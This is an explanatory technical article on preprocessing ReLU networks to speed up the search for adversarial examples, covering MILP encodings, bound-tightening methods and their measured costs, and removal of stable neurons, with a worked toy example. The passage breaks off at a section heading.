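# Preprocessing neural networks to speed up the search for adversarial examples

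## The search for adversarial examples as an optimisation problem

An adversarial example is an input that differs only slightly from an ordinary one but makes a trained neural network give a wrong output. For example, an image classifier may label a handwritten 7 correctly, but label it 2 after someone changes the brightness of the pixels by amounts that a person would hardly notice. Researchers search for such inputs to measure how robust a network is. The search is conclusive if it finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists near the original input.

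Searching for an adversarial example means finding how far the network's score for the correct answer can fall, relative to its score for a wrong one, while the input stays within fixed limits. This is a constrained optimisation problem, and solving it exactly becomes very hard as networks grow. Preprocessing reduces the number of cases the search has to go through. Before the search begins, a program works out the range of values that each neuron in the trained network can take, removes the neurons whose behaviour never changes within the limits, and labels others by the direction of change that favours a wrong output.

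### Networks, boxes and margins

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) defines a layer by a matrix of weights A, a list of biases b and an activation function f. The layer turns its input x into f(Ax + b), which is the input of the next layer. Each entry of Ax + b belongs to one neuron and is called that neuron's pre-activation. In a ReLU network the activation function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer usually has no activation function. A ReLU network is therefore linear except for a bend at zero in each neuron. These bends let it compute things that no linear function can, such as the larger of two numbers, which one of Bollig's examples computes with three ReLUs.

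The perturbation box is the set of inputs that the search may consider. Each input value may differ from its original value by at most a fixed amount ε, independently of the others. Pixel values must also stay within a valid range, such as 0 to 1, but the set remains a box after these limits are applied. Two linear inequalities per input value describe the box completely, which makes it convenient for optimisation. However, the box is only a crude approximation of the set of inputs that look the same to a person, and Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) list a better definition of similarity among the open research problems in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*.

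A classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest. The margin is the score for the correct class minus the score for one rival class. An input in the box is adversarial when the margin is negative. With ten classes there are nine margins, and the network is safe on the box only if all nine stay at zero or above. A search commonly handles one rival at a time, and g denotes the margin against that rival.

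A network small enough to check by hand helps distinguish these definitions. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and the original input is (0, 0).

- First layer: a1 = x1 + x2, a2 = x1 − x2, a3 = x1 + x2 + 3, with ReLU outputs h1, h2, h3.
- Second layer: b1 = h1 + h2 − h3 − 1, b2 = h1 − h2 + 1.
- Margin: g = 2.5 − ReLU(b2) + 4·ReLU(b1).

At the original input, the first layer gives h1 = 0, h2 = 0 and h3 = 3. Then b1 = −4 and b2 = 1, so g = 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the classification is correct. At the corner (1, 1), the first layer gives h1 = 2, h2 = 0 and h3 = 5. Then b1 = −4 and b2 = 3, so g = 2.5 − 3 = −0.5 and the corner is an adversarial example.

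### Three tasks

The easiest task is to find any adversarial example, meaning any input in the box with g < 0. For the example network, (1, 1) is one.

A second task is to find the nearest adversarial example. The box has no fixed size, and the search minimises the distance from the original input subject to the network's being wrong. Tjeng and colleagues show how to write the usual distances into the problem. If the distance is the largest change to any single input value, one extra variable is enough. It must be at least as large as every change up or down, and the solver minimises it. The sum of all changes needs one extra variable per input value. The ordinary straight-line distance makes the objective quadratic, which requires a different kind of solver. An indirect method is to solve the first task repeatedly for boxes of different sizes, halving the range of possible sizes each time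 to approach the smallest box that contains an adversarial example.

The third task is to prove that no adversarial example exists, that is, that g ≥ 0 for every input in the box. Testing cannot establish this because the box contains infinitely many inputs, but a mathematical argument sometimes can. If the inputs of the example network may move by at most r, then x1 + x2 is at most 2r, so h1 is at most 2r, and since h2 is never negative, b2 is at most 2r + 1. The term 4·ReLU(b1) can only raise the margin. Hence g is at least 2.5 − (2r + 1) = 1.5 − 2r everywhere in the box. For r = 0.7 this lower bound is 0.1, so no adversarial example lies within 0.7 of the original input. The same reasoning settles the second task, because on the diagonal x1 = x2 = t, for t between 0 and 1, the margin is exactly 1.5 − 2t. The two scores therefore tie at (0.75, 0.75), and the network misclassifies inputs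 just beyond that point on the diagonal.

A verifier is a program that tries either to find an adversarial example or to prove that there is none. It is complete if it always succeeds given enough time. Incomplete verifiers are faster but leave some inputs undecided, and in practice a complete verifier with a time limit also leaves some undecided. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, point out that even small networks have inputs on which every known attack fails and the best verifiers cannot prove that there is no adversarial example.

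### Following the gradient

Most attacks do not solve the problem exactly. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, starts at some point of the box, often a random one, and computes how the network's error changes with each input value. It then moves every input value by a small fixed step in the direction that increases the error. PGD resets any value that leaves the box to the nearest limit, then repeats the procedure. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) gives the rule as x(t+1) = Π(x(t) + α·sgn(∇L)), where L is the loss function that measures the error, α is the step size and Π is the return to the box. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of full length ε. Each step of PGD needs one pass forward through the network and one pass back, so the attack needs little computation even on networks far too large for any exact method. However, PGD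 is not guaranteed to find an adversarial example. According to Tjeng and colleagues, it succeeds if and only if its starting point lies in the basin of attraction of some adversarial example, meaning the region from which the steps lead there.

The example network shows both outcomes if PGD lowers g directly. Starting from (0.2, −0.1) with steps of 0.25, PGD first raises x2 alone, then both inputs, and after four steps reaches (0.7, 0.9), where g = −0.1. Starting from (−0.5, 0.2), it never moves. Both a1 and a2 are negative there, so h1 = h2 = 0, b1 is negative and b2 = 1. As a result, g is 1.5 at and around that point, and its gradient is zero. The same holds throughout the triangle where x1 is below −|x2|, a quarter of the box. The original input is also a bad starting point, because it is at the tip of that triangle and most software treats the slope of the ReLU at zero as 0.

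### Turning a ReLU into linear constraints

A systematic search needs the whole network in the form of constraints. The weighted sums are linear equations already, so only the ReLUs need work. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) is optimisation with linear constraints in which some variables may only be whole numbers, and one variable that is either 0 or 1 is enough to express a ReLU exactly. Let z be the pre-activation and y = max(0, z) the output, and suppose that z is known to stay between a lower bound l < 0 and an upper bound u > 0 over the whole box. Tjeng and colleagues use these constraints:

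- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)
- a is 0 or 1

The binary variable a records whether the ReLU is on or off. (It has nothing to do with a1, a2 and a3 in the example network, which are pre-activations.)

Checking both values of a shows that the encoding is correct. If a = 0, the third constraint becomes y ≤ 0, which together with the first gives y = 0. The second then gives z ≤ 0, and the fourth becomes 0 ≤ z − l, which always holds because l is a lower bound on z. So a = 0 means that the pre-activation is at most zero and the output is zero. If a = 1, the fourth constraint becomes y ≤ z, which together with the second gives y = z. The first then gives z ≥ 0, and the third becomes y ≤ u, which also always holds. At z = 0, a can take either value, and y = 0 in both cases.

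This encoding is correct with any valid bounds, however loose, but tighter bounds make it much easier to solve, and a preprocessing program has to compute them first. Sometimes the bounds make the binary variable unnecessary. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU passes its input unchanged everywhere in the box, so y = z. If u ≤ 0, its output is always zero. In both cases the neuron is stable. A neuron is called unstable if nobody has shown it to be stable, so the label depends partly on the available bounds. For example, a neuron whose pre-activation is always positive still counts as unstable while its lower bound is −0.3.

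The complete MILP minimises g subject to the box inequalities, the linear equations of the layers and the ReLU constraints. If the minimum is negative, the solution contains an adversarial example; otherwise, there is none. Without prior analysis, the encoding of the example network has five binary variables, one each for a1, a2, a3, b1 and b2.

### Why the number of unstable neurons matters

Once every binary variable has a value, only linear constraints remain, and the resulting linear program is easy to solve. In the example network, when a1, a3 and b2 are on and a2 and b1 are off, the margin is 1.5 − x1 − x2, which has its minimum of −0.5 at the corner (1, 1). One could solve a linear program for every pattern and keep the lowest minimum, but each unstable neuron doubles the number of patterns, so U unstable neurons give up to 2^U. The example has 32 patterns. One of the image classifiers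 that Tjeng and colleagues examined has 4,804 ReLUs, and 2^4,804 has 1,447 digits.

Many of these patterns are impossible, because the neurons all depend on the same inputs. Of the example network's 32 patterns, only six occur anywhere in the box. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper limit on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) for the number of linear pieces in a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons in each hidden layer. This limit is manageable for two inputs but no help for an image, where d is the number of pixels.

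Solvers avoid checking every case individually by using branch and bound, which fixes a few binary variables, computes a lower bound on g over all the remaining possibilities, and discards the whole branch if the bound is above zero. Otherwise it fixes another variable and repeats. A good bound when few variables are fixed eliminates an enormous number of patterns at once. Still, Zhang and colleagues report that a standard solver can take hours on a small network trained without strong regularisation. In the worst case, the work grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

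That growth may be inherent in the problem. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repairs flaws in earlier proofs that it is NP-complete to decide, given a ReLU network and linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, whether any input satisfies them all. This is the general form of the search for adversarial examples. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and NP-complete if its own solutions can also be checked quickly. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem.

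The hardness proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of choosing values for variables so that every clause in a list is true, where each clause is an "or" of three variables or their negations. A network can evaluate these clauses. The negation of x is 1 − x, an "or" needs one ReLU, and the sum of the results is the number of clauses that hold. The hard part is forcing the inputs to be 0 or 1, because a network also accepts everything in between. Sälzer and Lange require the function max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½ to be zero, which happens only at x = 0 and x = 1. The corresponding step in an earlier proof allowed every value between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single layer and a single output.

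The other half of Sälzer and Lange's result, that the problem lies in NP, matters more for preprocessing. The proof needs a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Sälzer and Lange use the on/off pattern of the ReLUs, because a linear program can solve the rest once that pattern is fixed. The problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs. A stable ReLU is linear on the box and adds no cases, so the difficulty comes from the unstable neurons. A program that proves that some neurons are stable removes part of what makes the problem hard.

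An NP-hard problem may be solvable in less than exponential time. Until recently many researchers would have largely ruled this out, relying on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) on n variables, for some constant c > 0. OpenAI and then Anthropic refuted it in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. A month later, Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Froese and colleagues had argued that, if the hypothesis holds, going through all linear pieces of a network is essentially the best possible method. That argument no longer applies, though its conclusion may still be true, as Fortnow notes of such results in general. The NP-hardness results of Froese and colleagues never depended on the hypothesis.

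The new algorithm doesn't yet help anyone test a network. It solves 3-SAT and its close relatives, but Fortnow points out that it doesn't help with other NP problems whose translation into 3-SAT adds too many variables. It also has no practical use so far, because it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store. Szeider calculated this bound from OpenAI's own parameters in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*.

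### Exact simplifications, relaxations and restrictions

Preprocessing replaces the original problem with an easier one, and the usefulness of the answer depends on how the solutions of the two problems compare.

An exact simplification leaves the answer unchanged. For example, if a neuron's pre-activation z is never negative in the box, replacing y = max(0, z) with y = z is exact, because both formulas give the same output for every allowed input. A search can also use a simplification that loses some adversarial examples, as long as it keeps at least one whenever any exist.

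The standard relaxation lets the binary variable a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the MILP into a linear program but admits extra solutions. The output y can then exceed max(0, z) and rise as far as u(z − l)/(u − l), the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. In the example network, a1 ranges from −2 to 2. At the input (0.6, 0.6) the true value of h1 is 1.2, but the relaxation allows 1.6. Then b2 = 2.6 and g = −0.1, which looks like an adversarial example, but the true margin at that input is 0.3. Relaxations are useful for proofs because their minimum can never be higher than the true minimum, so if the relaxed margin stays above zero, the network is safe. If it does not, the question stays open until someone refines the bound or finds a real adversarial example, as Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) say of the bounds in current verifiers in *Clip-and-Verify*.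 Tight bounds matter because the closer l and u are to zero, the smaller the gap between the line and the ReLU.

A restriction can exclude solutions. If a search fixes a1 as off, then h1 = 0, b2 is at most 1, and g is at least 1.5, so the restricted problem has no adversarial example, although (1, 1) is one in the full problem. Fixing a1 as on and a2 as off would have kept it and removed two binary variables. Zhang and colleagues try to choose restrictions that keep a solution. They first run attacks that need little computation, collect the inputs that come closest to being adversarial examples, and fix binary variables to values that those inputs share. In another part of their method, they start from one such input and let only some of its variables change. Any solution found in these ways also solves the full problem, but the full problem may still have a solution when the restricted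 search finds none.

Some shortcuts both leave out real solutions and let in false ones. Even these can be useful in a search, because a candidate is easy to check by running the original network on it and looking at the margin. The candidate (0.6, 0.6) fails this test. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that used the same kind of check. When two verifiers disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to supply a counterexample, and the organisers accepted its answer if and only if the counterexample was valid. They ran the network on the supplied input themselves and ignored the outputs that the tools had reported, some of which were missing or did not match.

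There is no comparable test for a proof that no adversarial example exists. A verifier may use exact simplifications and relaxations because they cannot exclude an existing adversarial example, but it may not rely on restrictions, which can. If a verifier had fixed a1 as off and treated the result as a proof, it would have declared the example network safe on a box that contains the adversarial example (1, 1).

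## Computing bounds on every neuron before the search

The MILP encoding of a ReLU needs a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the neuron's pre-activation. Tighter bounds show that more neurons are stable and reduce the relaxation error for the rest. *Optimizing over an ensemble of neural networks* (Wang, Lozano and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of this error. If the bounds are −20 and 10 and the pre-activation is −5, the relaxation allows an output of 5, with the binary variable at 0.5, although the true output is 0. With a lower bound of −5, the relaxation allows only the correct output at that point.

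Tighter bounds take longer to compute, so a program has to balance tightness against computing time. The main methods, from loosest to tightest, are interval arithmetic, linear bounds with back-substitution, linear programs and MILPs. We can compare them on the two neurons in the second layer of the example network, b1 = h1 + h2 − h3 − 1 and b2 = h1 − h2 + 1. Their true ranges over the whole box are −4 to −2 for b1 and −1 to 3 for b2.

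### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic starts from the ranges of the inputs and moves forward one layer at a time. Take a neuron with bias c and weights w_i, whose inputs y_i lie between p_i and q_i. Its bounds are:

- l = c + the sum of w_i·p_i over the positive weights + the sum of w_i·q_i over the negative weights
- u = c + the sum of w_i·q_i over the positive weights + the sum of w_i·p_i over the negative weights

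After the first layer, the inputs y_i are ReLU outputs, so each lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u), where l and u are the bounds of the neuron that produced it. In the example network, h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2, and h3 lies between 1 and 5. Interval arithmetic therefore gives b1 an upper bound of 2 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 2 and a lower bound of 0 + 0 − 5 − 1 = −6, so b1 still counts as unstable.

No input produces a value near the upper bound of 2. Reaching it would require h1 = 2, h2 = 2 and h3 = 1 at the same time, but these occur only at (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1) respectively. Interval arithmetic combines the extremes of different neurons as if they could occur together. This does not loosen the bounds in the first layer, because the input values can vary independently, so Tjeng and colleagues never use a slower method there.

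The errors accumulate in later layers. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (Plate, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) shows a network with ten hidden layers in which the interval bounds grow exponentially with depth. Using linear programs reduced the bounds in the last layer by a factor of roughly 100, but the bounds still grew exponentially.

Interval arithmetic takes little more computation than running the network twice. *ReLU networks as surrogate models in mixed-integer linear programs* (Grimstad and Andersson, 2019) timed several bounding methods on pairs of small networks. For networks with 160 hidden neurons each, interval arithmetic took 0.29 seconds.

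### Linear bounds with back-substitution

The bound on b1 improves if the program tracks how h1, h2 and h3 depend on the same inputs. CROWN, published in 2018, does this by bounding each neuron with a linear function of the inputs instead of a number. In *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, LeCates and Wu (2026) treat CROWN as equivalent to DeepPoly, which another group published in 2019.

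The method encloses the ReLU of each unstable neuron between two straight lines:

α·z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where α is any number from 0 to 1.

The upper line comes from the standard relaxation, and the lower line passes through the origin with slope α. A stable neuron needs no such approximation.

To find an upper bound on a neuron, the program first writes its pre-activation as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. It replaces each output with a line that bounds it in terms of its own pre-activation z, using the upper line where the weight is positive and the lower line where it is negative. It then replaces each z with the weighted sum that defines it, collects the terms, and repeats the procedure until only the network's inputs remain. It maximizes the resulting linear function over the input box by setting each input to its upper limit if its coefficient is positive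 and to its lower limit if it is negative. For a lower bound, the program swaps the two lines and takes the minimum.

Since a1 and a2 both range from −2 to 2, their upper lines are h1 ≤ (a1 + 2)/2 and h2 ≤ (a2 + 2)/2. The neuron a3 is always positive, so h3 = a3 = x1 + x2 + 3. Substituting gives

b1 ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 − (x1 + x2 + 3) − 1 = −x2 − 2.

Since x2 is at least −1, b1 is at most −1, so it is always off and needs no binary variable. This bound differs from the interval bound because the terms in x1 cancel in the substitution.

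The lines for one layer depend on the bounds of the layers before it, so CROWN handles the layers in order and starts a new backward pass from each. The total number of steps through layers therefore grows with the square of the depth. A faster variant, CROWN-IBP, bounds the hidden layers with interval arithmetic and makes a single backward pass from the output, but its bounds are looser.

The quality of the bounds also depends on the slopes of the lower lines. The usual rule sets the slope α to 1 if u is at least |l|, and to 0 otherwise. In the example network, this gives α = 1 for both a1 and a2. The lower bound on b1 is then the minimum of x1 − x2 − 4, which is −6, no better than the interval bound. The upper bound on b2 is 4, worse than the interval bound of 3. A program can avoid looser bounds than intervals give by computing both and keeping the tighter one.

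### Optimising the slopes

Every slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a program can search for the best one. With α = 1 for a1 and α = 0 for a2, the lower bound on b1 becomes a1 − a3 − 1 = −4, which is the true minimum. α-CROWN searches for such slopes using the same procedure as a PGD attack, but changes slopes instead of pixels. Each step moves every α in the direction that tightens the bound, while keeping α between 0 and 1. The search can stop after any number of steps and still return a valid bound.

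In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used these bounds to replace linear programs inside a branch-and-bound verifier. If the ranges of the earlier neurons are fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as a linear program. However, α-CROWN can also improve those ranges, because they depend on slopes too. A linear program cannot do this, because treating the ranges as variables would make it nonlinear. In one example they plot, the optimised bound starts well below that of the linear program and soon exceeds it.

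The computation consists mostly of matrix operations, which suit a GPU, and it can process many branches at once. Xu and colleagues compared their verifier with an older one that solves linear programs and uses the same basic rule for choosing which neuron to split. On the easiest set of problems, for a small classifier of colour images, their verifier took 11.9 seconds on average and the older one took 522.5 seconds. Their verifier explored more branches (2,589 against 585) but spent far less time on each.

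During the search, back-substitution cannot detect some contradictions between branching decisions. A branch may fix one neuron as on and another as off even though no input produces that combination. Xu and colleagues prove that branch and bound with these bounds alone is not complete. Their verifier therefore solves linear programs when these faster bounds stop making progress.

More recent work has made the same computation faster. Luna, a program by LeCates and Wu, implements intervals, CROWN and α-CROWN in C++. They compared it with auto_LiRPA, the Python library behind the two best verifiers in the 2024 and 2025 verification competitions. Both programs ran on 11 benchmark sets from the 2025 competition, with 20 optimisation steps and a limit of 300 seconds per problem. On CPUs, Luna finished 1,974 of 2,004 problems and auto_LiRPA finished 1,887. With a GPU, both finished all of them,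 and Luna was roughly two to three times as fast. Their bounds were about equally tight.

Part of this gain comes from start-up time, which is 0.5 seconds for Luna and 4.8 seconds for auto_LiRPA. Start-up accounts for most of the difference on the smallest networks, but a program that bounds thousands of inputs in one run starts up only once. The comparison on larger networks is therefore more informative. On image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, Luna took 13.3 seconds on a GPU and auto_LiRPA took 25.4 seconds. A GPU does not help with every network. On collision-avoidance networks with 13,000 parameters, Luna averaged 1.4 seconds without a GPU and 3.9 seconds on the machine that had one.

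LeCates and Wu also correct a side effect of the optimisation. Changing the slopes to improve the bound on the output sometimes loosens the range of a neuron in the middle of the network, which can make more neurons unstable. Luna therefore always uses the tightest range found so far for each neuron. Like other leading verifiers, it computes with floating-point numbers, so its guarantees hold only up to rounding error.

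### Two linear programs per neuron

Back-substitution uses one lower line for each ReLU, but y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z both hold, and a linear program can include both. Bounding a neuron requires solving two linear programs subject to the relaxed constraints of all earlier layers, one that minimises the neuron's pre-activation and one that maximises it. For b1 the bounds are −4 and −1, the same as with the best slopes.

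Bounding neurons with linear programs is slow because there are so many programs to solve. For the classifier with 4,804 ReLUs that Tjeng and colleagues examined, two per neuron would require 9,608 for every image, and those for deeper neurons have more constraints. On the pairs of networks for which intervals took 0.29 seconds, Grimstad and Andersson's linear programs took 6 seconds. The neurons in a layer do not depend on each other, so their bounds can be computed in parallel, as Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023) do in *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*.

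### Two MILPs per neuron

If the binary variables of the earlier layers stay whole numbers, the minimum and maximum are exact. For b1 they are −4 and −2. Each of these MILPs contains only the layers before the neuron, so it is smaller than the main problem, but it is still NP-hard and gains binary variables with every layer. On the same pairs of networks, Grimstad and Andersson spent 196 seconds on the MILPs, 33 times as long as on the linear programs, even though they stopped each MILP after one second.

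Stopping the solver early is safe only if the program takes the relaxed bound, usually called the best bound or the dual bound, as the neuron's upper bound. While maximising a pre-activation, the solver keeps both this bound, which no input can exceed, and the best feasible solution so far, which is the highest value it has reached with an actual input. The true maximum lies between the two, so the best feasible solution may be too low to serve as an upper bound.

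Confusing the relaxed bound with the best solution found can hide an adversarial example. Suppose a solver maximising b2 stops when it has tried only the input (1, −1), where b2 = −1, and the relaxed bound is 3. If the program records −1 as the upper bound, it will treat b2 as always off. The margin then becomes 2.5 everywhere, and the program will declare the network safe although (1, 1) is an adversarial example. If the program records 3 instead, it will correctly leave b2 as unstable. When the solver minimises b2, the valid lower bound is again the relaxed one, which lies below the best solution found.

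Tjeng and colleagues point out that an earlier paper had wrongly ruled out early stopping. Badilla and colleagues also take the relaxed bound when a MILP runs out of time, and use a formula that is quick to compute if the solver has not produced one. Wang and colleagues report that MILPs stopped after 5 seconds gave considerably tighter bounds than linear programs.

Wang and colleagues also limit the number of MILPs. They bound every neuron with linear programs, start the main search, and pause it after a certain number of branches. For each neuron, they measure the average amount by which the relaxed output exceeded the true ReLU output in those branches. They then solve two MILPs per neuron, but only for the neurons where this average error is large.

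The table gives the ranges that each method finds for the two neurons.

| Method | Range of b1 | Range of b2 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −6 to 2 | −1 to 3 |
| CROWN with the usual slopes | −6 to −1 | −2 to 4 |
| α-CROWN with the best slopes | −4 to −1 | −1 to 3 |
| Linear programs | −4 to −1 | −1 to 3 |
| MILPs (exact) | −4 to −2 | −1 to 3 |

### Stopping when the sign is settled

For b1, the MILP's upper bound of −2 is no more useful than the −1 from back-substitution, because either bound shows that the neuron is off and its output is exactly zero. Tjeng and colleagues use this fact in a procedure they call progressive bounds tightening. For each neuron, their program tries a list of bounding methods in order from fastest to slowest. With each method, it computes an upper bound and stops if that bound is zero or less. Otherwise it computes a lower bound and stops if that is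 zero or more. If the sign is still undetermined, it moves on to the next method and keeps the tightest bounds found so far.

In the example network, interval bounds put a3 between 1 and 5, so it is always positive. The interval bounds for a1 and a2 include both signs, and no other method can tighten them because bounds in the first layer are already exact. For b1, the upper bound from back-substitution is enough to show that it is never positive. Only b2 would go through every method on the list, and none can fix its sign because it can be either positive or negative. Three of the five binary variables remain, for a1, a2 and b2.

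Tjeng and colleagues used only intervals and linear programs, and suggested adding a method whose speed is between the two. Luna applies a similar rule with CROWN as the slower method. It keeps the interval bounds for neurons that those bounds prove stable, and runs back-substitution for the others.

Tjeng and colleagues removed one part of their preprocessing at a time to measure what each part contributes. They ran each version on a handwritten-digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs and let every pixel change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the average time per input.

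| Version | Computing bounds | Solving the main MILP | Total | Inputs that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 3.52 s | none |
| Without progressive tightening | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 7.77 s | none |
| Bounds computed once for all inputs | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 57.96 s | 0.47% |
| Symmetric bounds | 4,465.11 s | 133.03 s | 4,598.15 s | 3% |

Progressive tightening roughly halves the total time. Without it, the verifier solves linear programs for every neuron, including those that interval arithmetic would have settled. The search hardly changes, averaging 1.91 branches per input in both versions. In the full method, the bounds are so tight that the solver decides more than 95% of the inputs without branching.

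The symmetric version replaces l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. Three of the four earlier MILP verifiers that Tjeng and colleagues discuss did this. A neuron that ranges from −0.1 to 5, for example, gets bounds of −5 and 5. At a pre-activation of zero, the relaxation then allows an output of up to 2.5, compared with about 0.1 under the original bounds. Symmetric bounds increase the time for computing bounds far more than the time for the search, probably because a neuron with symmetric bounds never appears stable, so every linear program for a deeper neuron has to include relaxed constraints for all the neurons before it.

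These figures come from one network, which its designers trained to resist small perturbations. Such training tends to make many neurons stable, which favours the method. Without it, the bounds would show fewer neurons to be stable, and the search would take a larger share of the time.

### Once per network or once per input

The third row of the table gives the results for bounds that hold for every possible image, which a program could compute once, store with the network, and reuse for each new search. Tjeng and colleagues let each pixel take any value from 0 to 1 while computing these bounds, and imposed the limit of 0.1 only afterwards, in the main MILP. The table leaves out the 3,593 seconds it took to compute the reusable bounds.

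The shortcut is slower on this network for any number of inputs. It saves about 2 seconds of bounding per input but adds more than 56 seconds of search. For the 10,000 images of the standard test set, the full method would take about 10 hours and the shortcut nearly 7 days. The stored bounds are valid but too loose, because a neuron that keeps its sign on a small box around one image may well change sign somewhere among all possible images.

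Reuse makes sense when the box stays the same. The bounds of the hidden neurons depend on the box and not on the rival class, so one set is enough for all nine rivals of an image. (Bounds that take the rival class into account can be tighter, but then each rival needs its own.)

Grimstad and Andersson describe a case in which even bounds that take hours to compute could be worth storing. They planned the output of an offshore oil field with an optimisation model that contained ten small networks, each trained to imitate the flow through a well or a pipe. When the networks were deep, the solver found no feasible plan within an hour using interval bounds or bounds from linear programs. Computing exact bounds took 10,161 seconds, and the solver then found the optimal plan in 5 seconds. An operator who solves the model every day with small changes could reuse those bounds, provided that the changes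 leave them valid. Bounds are harder to reuse when testing a classifier on 10,000 images, because each image has a different box.

### When tighter bounds stop repaying their cost

In other experiments, Grimstad and Andersson found that the best method changes as the networks grow. They trained networks to imitate random quadratic functions, then minimised the output of one network while holding the output of another at a fixed value. The encoding is the same as in an adversarial search, though the problem is different. The table shows the average total time over five problems of each size, including the time to compute bounds. Each problem had a limit of 600 seconds.

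| Inputs | Neurons in the hidden layers | Intervals | Linear programs | MILPs stopped after 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40, 20 | 0.48 s | 0.60 s | 4.01 s |
| 4 | 50, 20 | 3.58 s | 2.05 s | 8.93 s |
| 5 | 50, 30, 30 | 204.3 s (4 solved) | 140.1 s (4 solved) | 108.8 s |
| 6 | 80, 40, 40 | 433.3 s (2 solved) | 301.0 s (3 solved) | 273.9 s |

The solver finished all five problems wherever the table gives no number. On the smallest networks, the search is so short that better bounds cannot save much time. On the largest, MILP bounds took 196 seconds to compute, but the search then took 78 seconds, compared with 433 seconds using interval bounds.

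Badilla and colleagues studied the same trade-off on adversarial examples. They trained 96 fully connected classifiers of handwritten digits, using four architectures and various regularisation and pruning settings, and computed bounds with both linear programs and MILPs. The two sets of bounds were very similar. In the worst case, on a network with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons, the linear program's bound was twice as large as the exact one. The difference grew exponentially from layer to layer.

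They then searched for adversarial examples around ten images on one network of each architecture, allowing an hour for each search. With MILP bounds, the solver solved the most searches to optimality. However, counting all searches that got within 1% of the optimum, linear-program bounds did better overall. Linear-program bounds beat MILP bounds on a network with two hidden layers of 800 neurons, while MILP bounds did best on the deepest networks. On shallow networks, a crude formula that gives every neuron in a layer the same bound worked about as well as any other method.

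Badilla and colleagues did not include the time spent computing bounds in the search time, so MILPs would look worse in a test where every input needs new bounds. Their crude formula is also looser than interval arithmetic, so the results do not measure how much linear programs gain over interval arithmetic.

Plate and colleagues measured that gain on 1,080 small networks. The networks approximate three standard test functions of two variables, have one to ten hidden layers of 25 or 50 neurons, and differ in activation function and regularisation. The task was to find the lowest output of each network within 300 seconds. Compared with intervals, linear programs reduced the average width of the ranges by 46% and raised the share of stable neurons by 5.5 percentage points. Solving time fell by 43% on the problems that the solver finished with both kinds of bounds, but the number of solved problems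 rose only from 911 to 912.

Another of their experiments shows that narrower ranges do little by themselves to shorten the solving time. Multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by a positive number c and dividing the weights on its output by c leaves the network's function unchanged. Plate and colleagues chose these factors to make the weights as small as possible, which reduced the widths of the ranges to 39% of their former value, a larger reduction than linear programs had achieved. But the solving time fell only to 94% of its former value. Rescaling cannot change the sign of a pre-activation, so it made no additional neurons stable.

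Plate and colleagues did not test MILP bounds because, they argued, computing them soon takes more time than it saves. Grimstad and Andersson's results contradict this for their largest networks, at least when each MILP stops after a second. But the objection holds for adversarial searches on the classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, where the main search takes only 0.08 seconds per input on average, so tighter bounds could save no more than that.

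## Removing neurons whose behaviour is fixed

In the example network, the bounds show that b1 is always off and a3 is always on. A solver can therefore drop the binary variables for these two neurons, but their other variables and equations stay in the problem. Preprocessing can rewrite the network without such neurons, so the verifier starts with a smaller network.

### Deleting neurons that are always off

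A neuron that is always off adds nothing to the next layer, so the program deletes it together with its edges. In the example network, b1 goes first, along with the term 4·ReLU(b1) in the margin. The output h3 fed only b1, so nothing depends on it any more, and the program deletes that neuron too. This leaves

g = 2.5 − ReLU(h1 − h2 + 1),

with three binary variables, for a1, a2 and b2. At most 8 of the original 32 on/off patterns remain, and the lowest margin is still −0.5 at (1, 1).

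The two networks give the same margin at every input in the box, because each step replaced an expression with another that has the same value there. Outside the box, the margins can differ. At (6, 1), for example, b1 is 1 and the original margin is 3.5, but the reduced network gives −0.5 and so misclassifies an input that the original classifies correctly. Anyone who enlarges the box therefore has to start again from the original network. The two networks still match on any smaller box inside the old one. Branch and bound only narrows the set of inputs, so a verifier can run the whole search on the reduced network.

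### Replacing neurons that are always on

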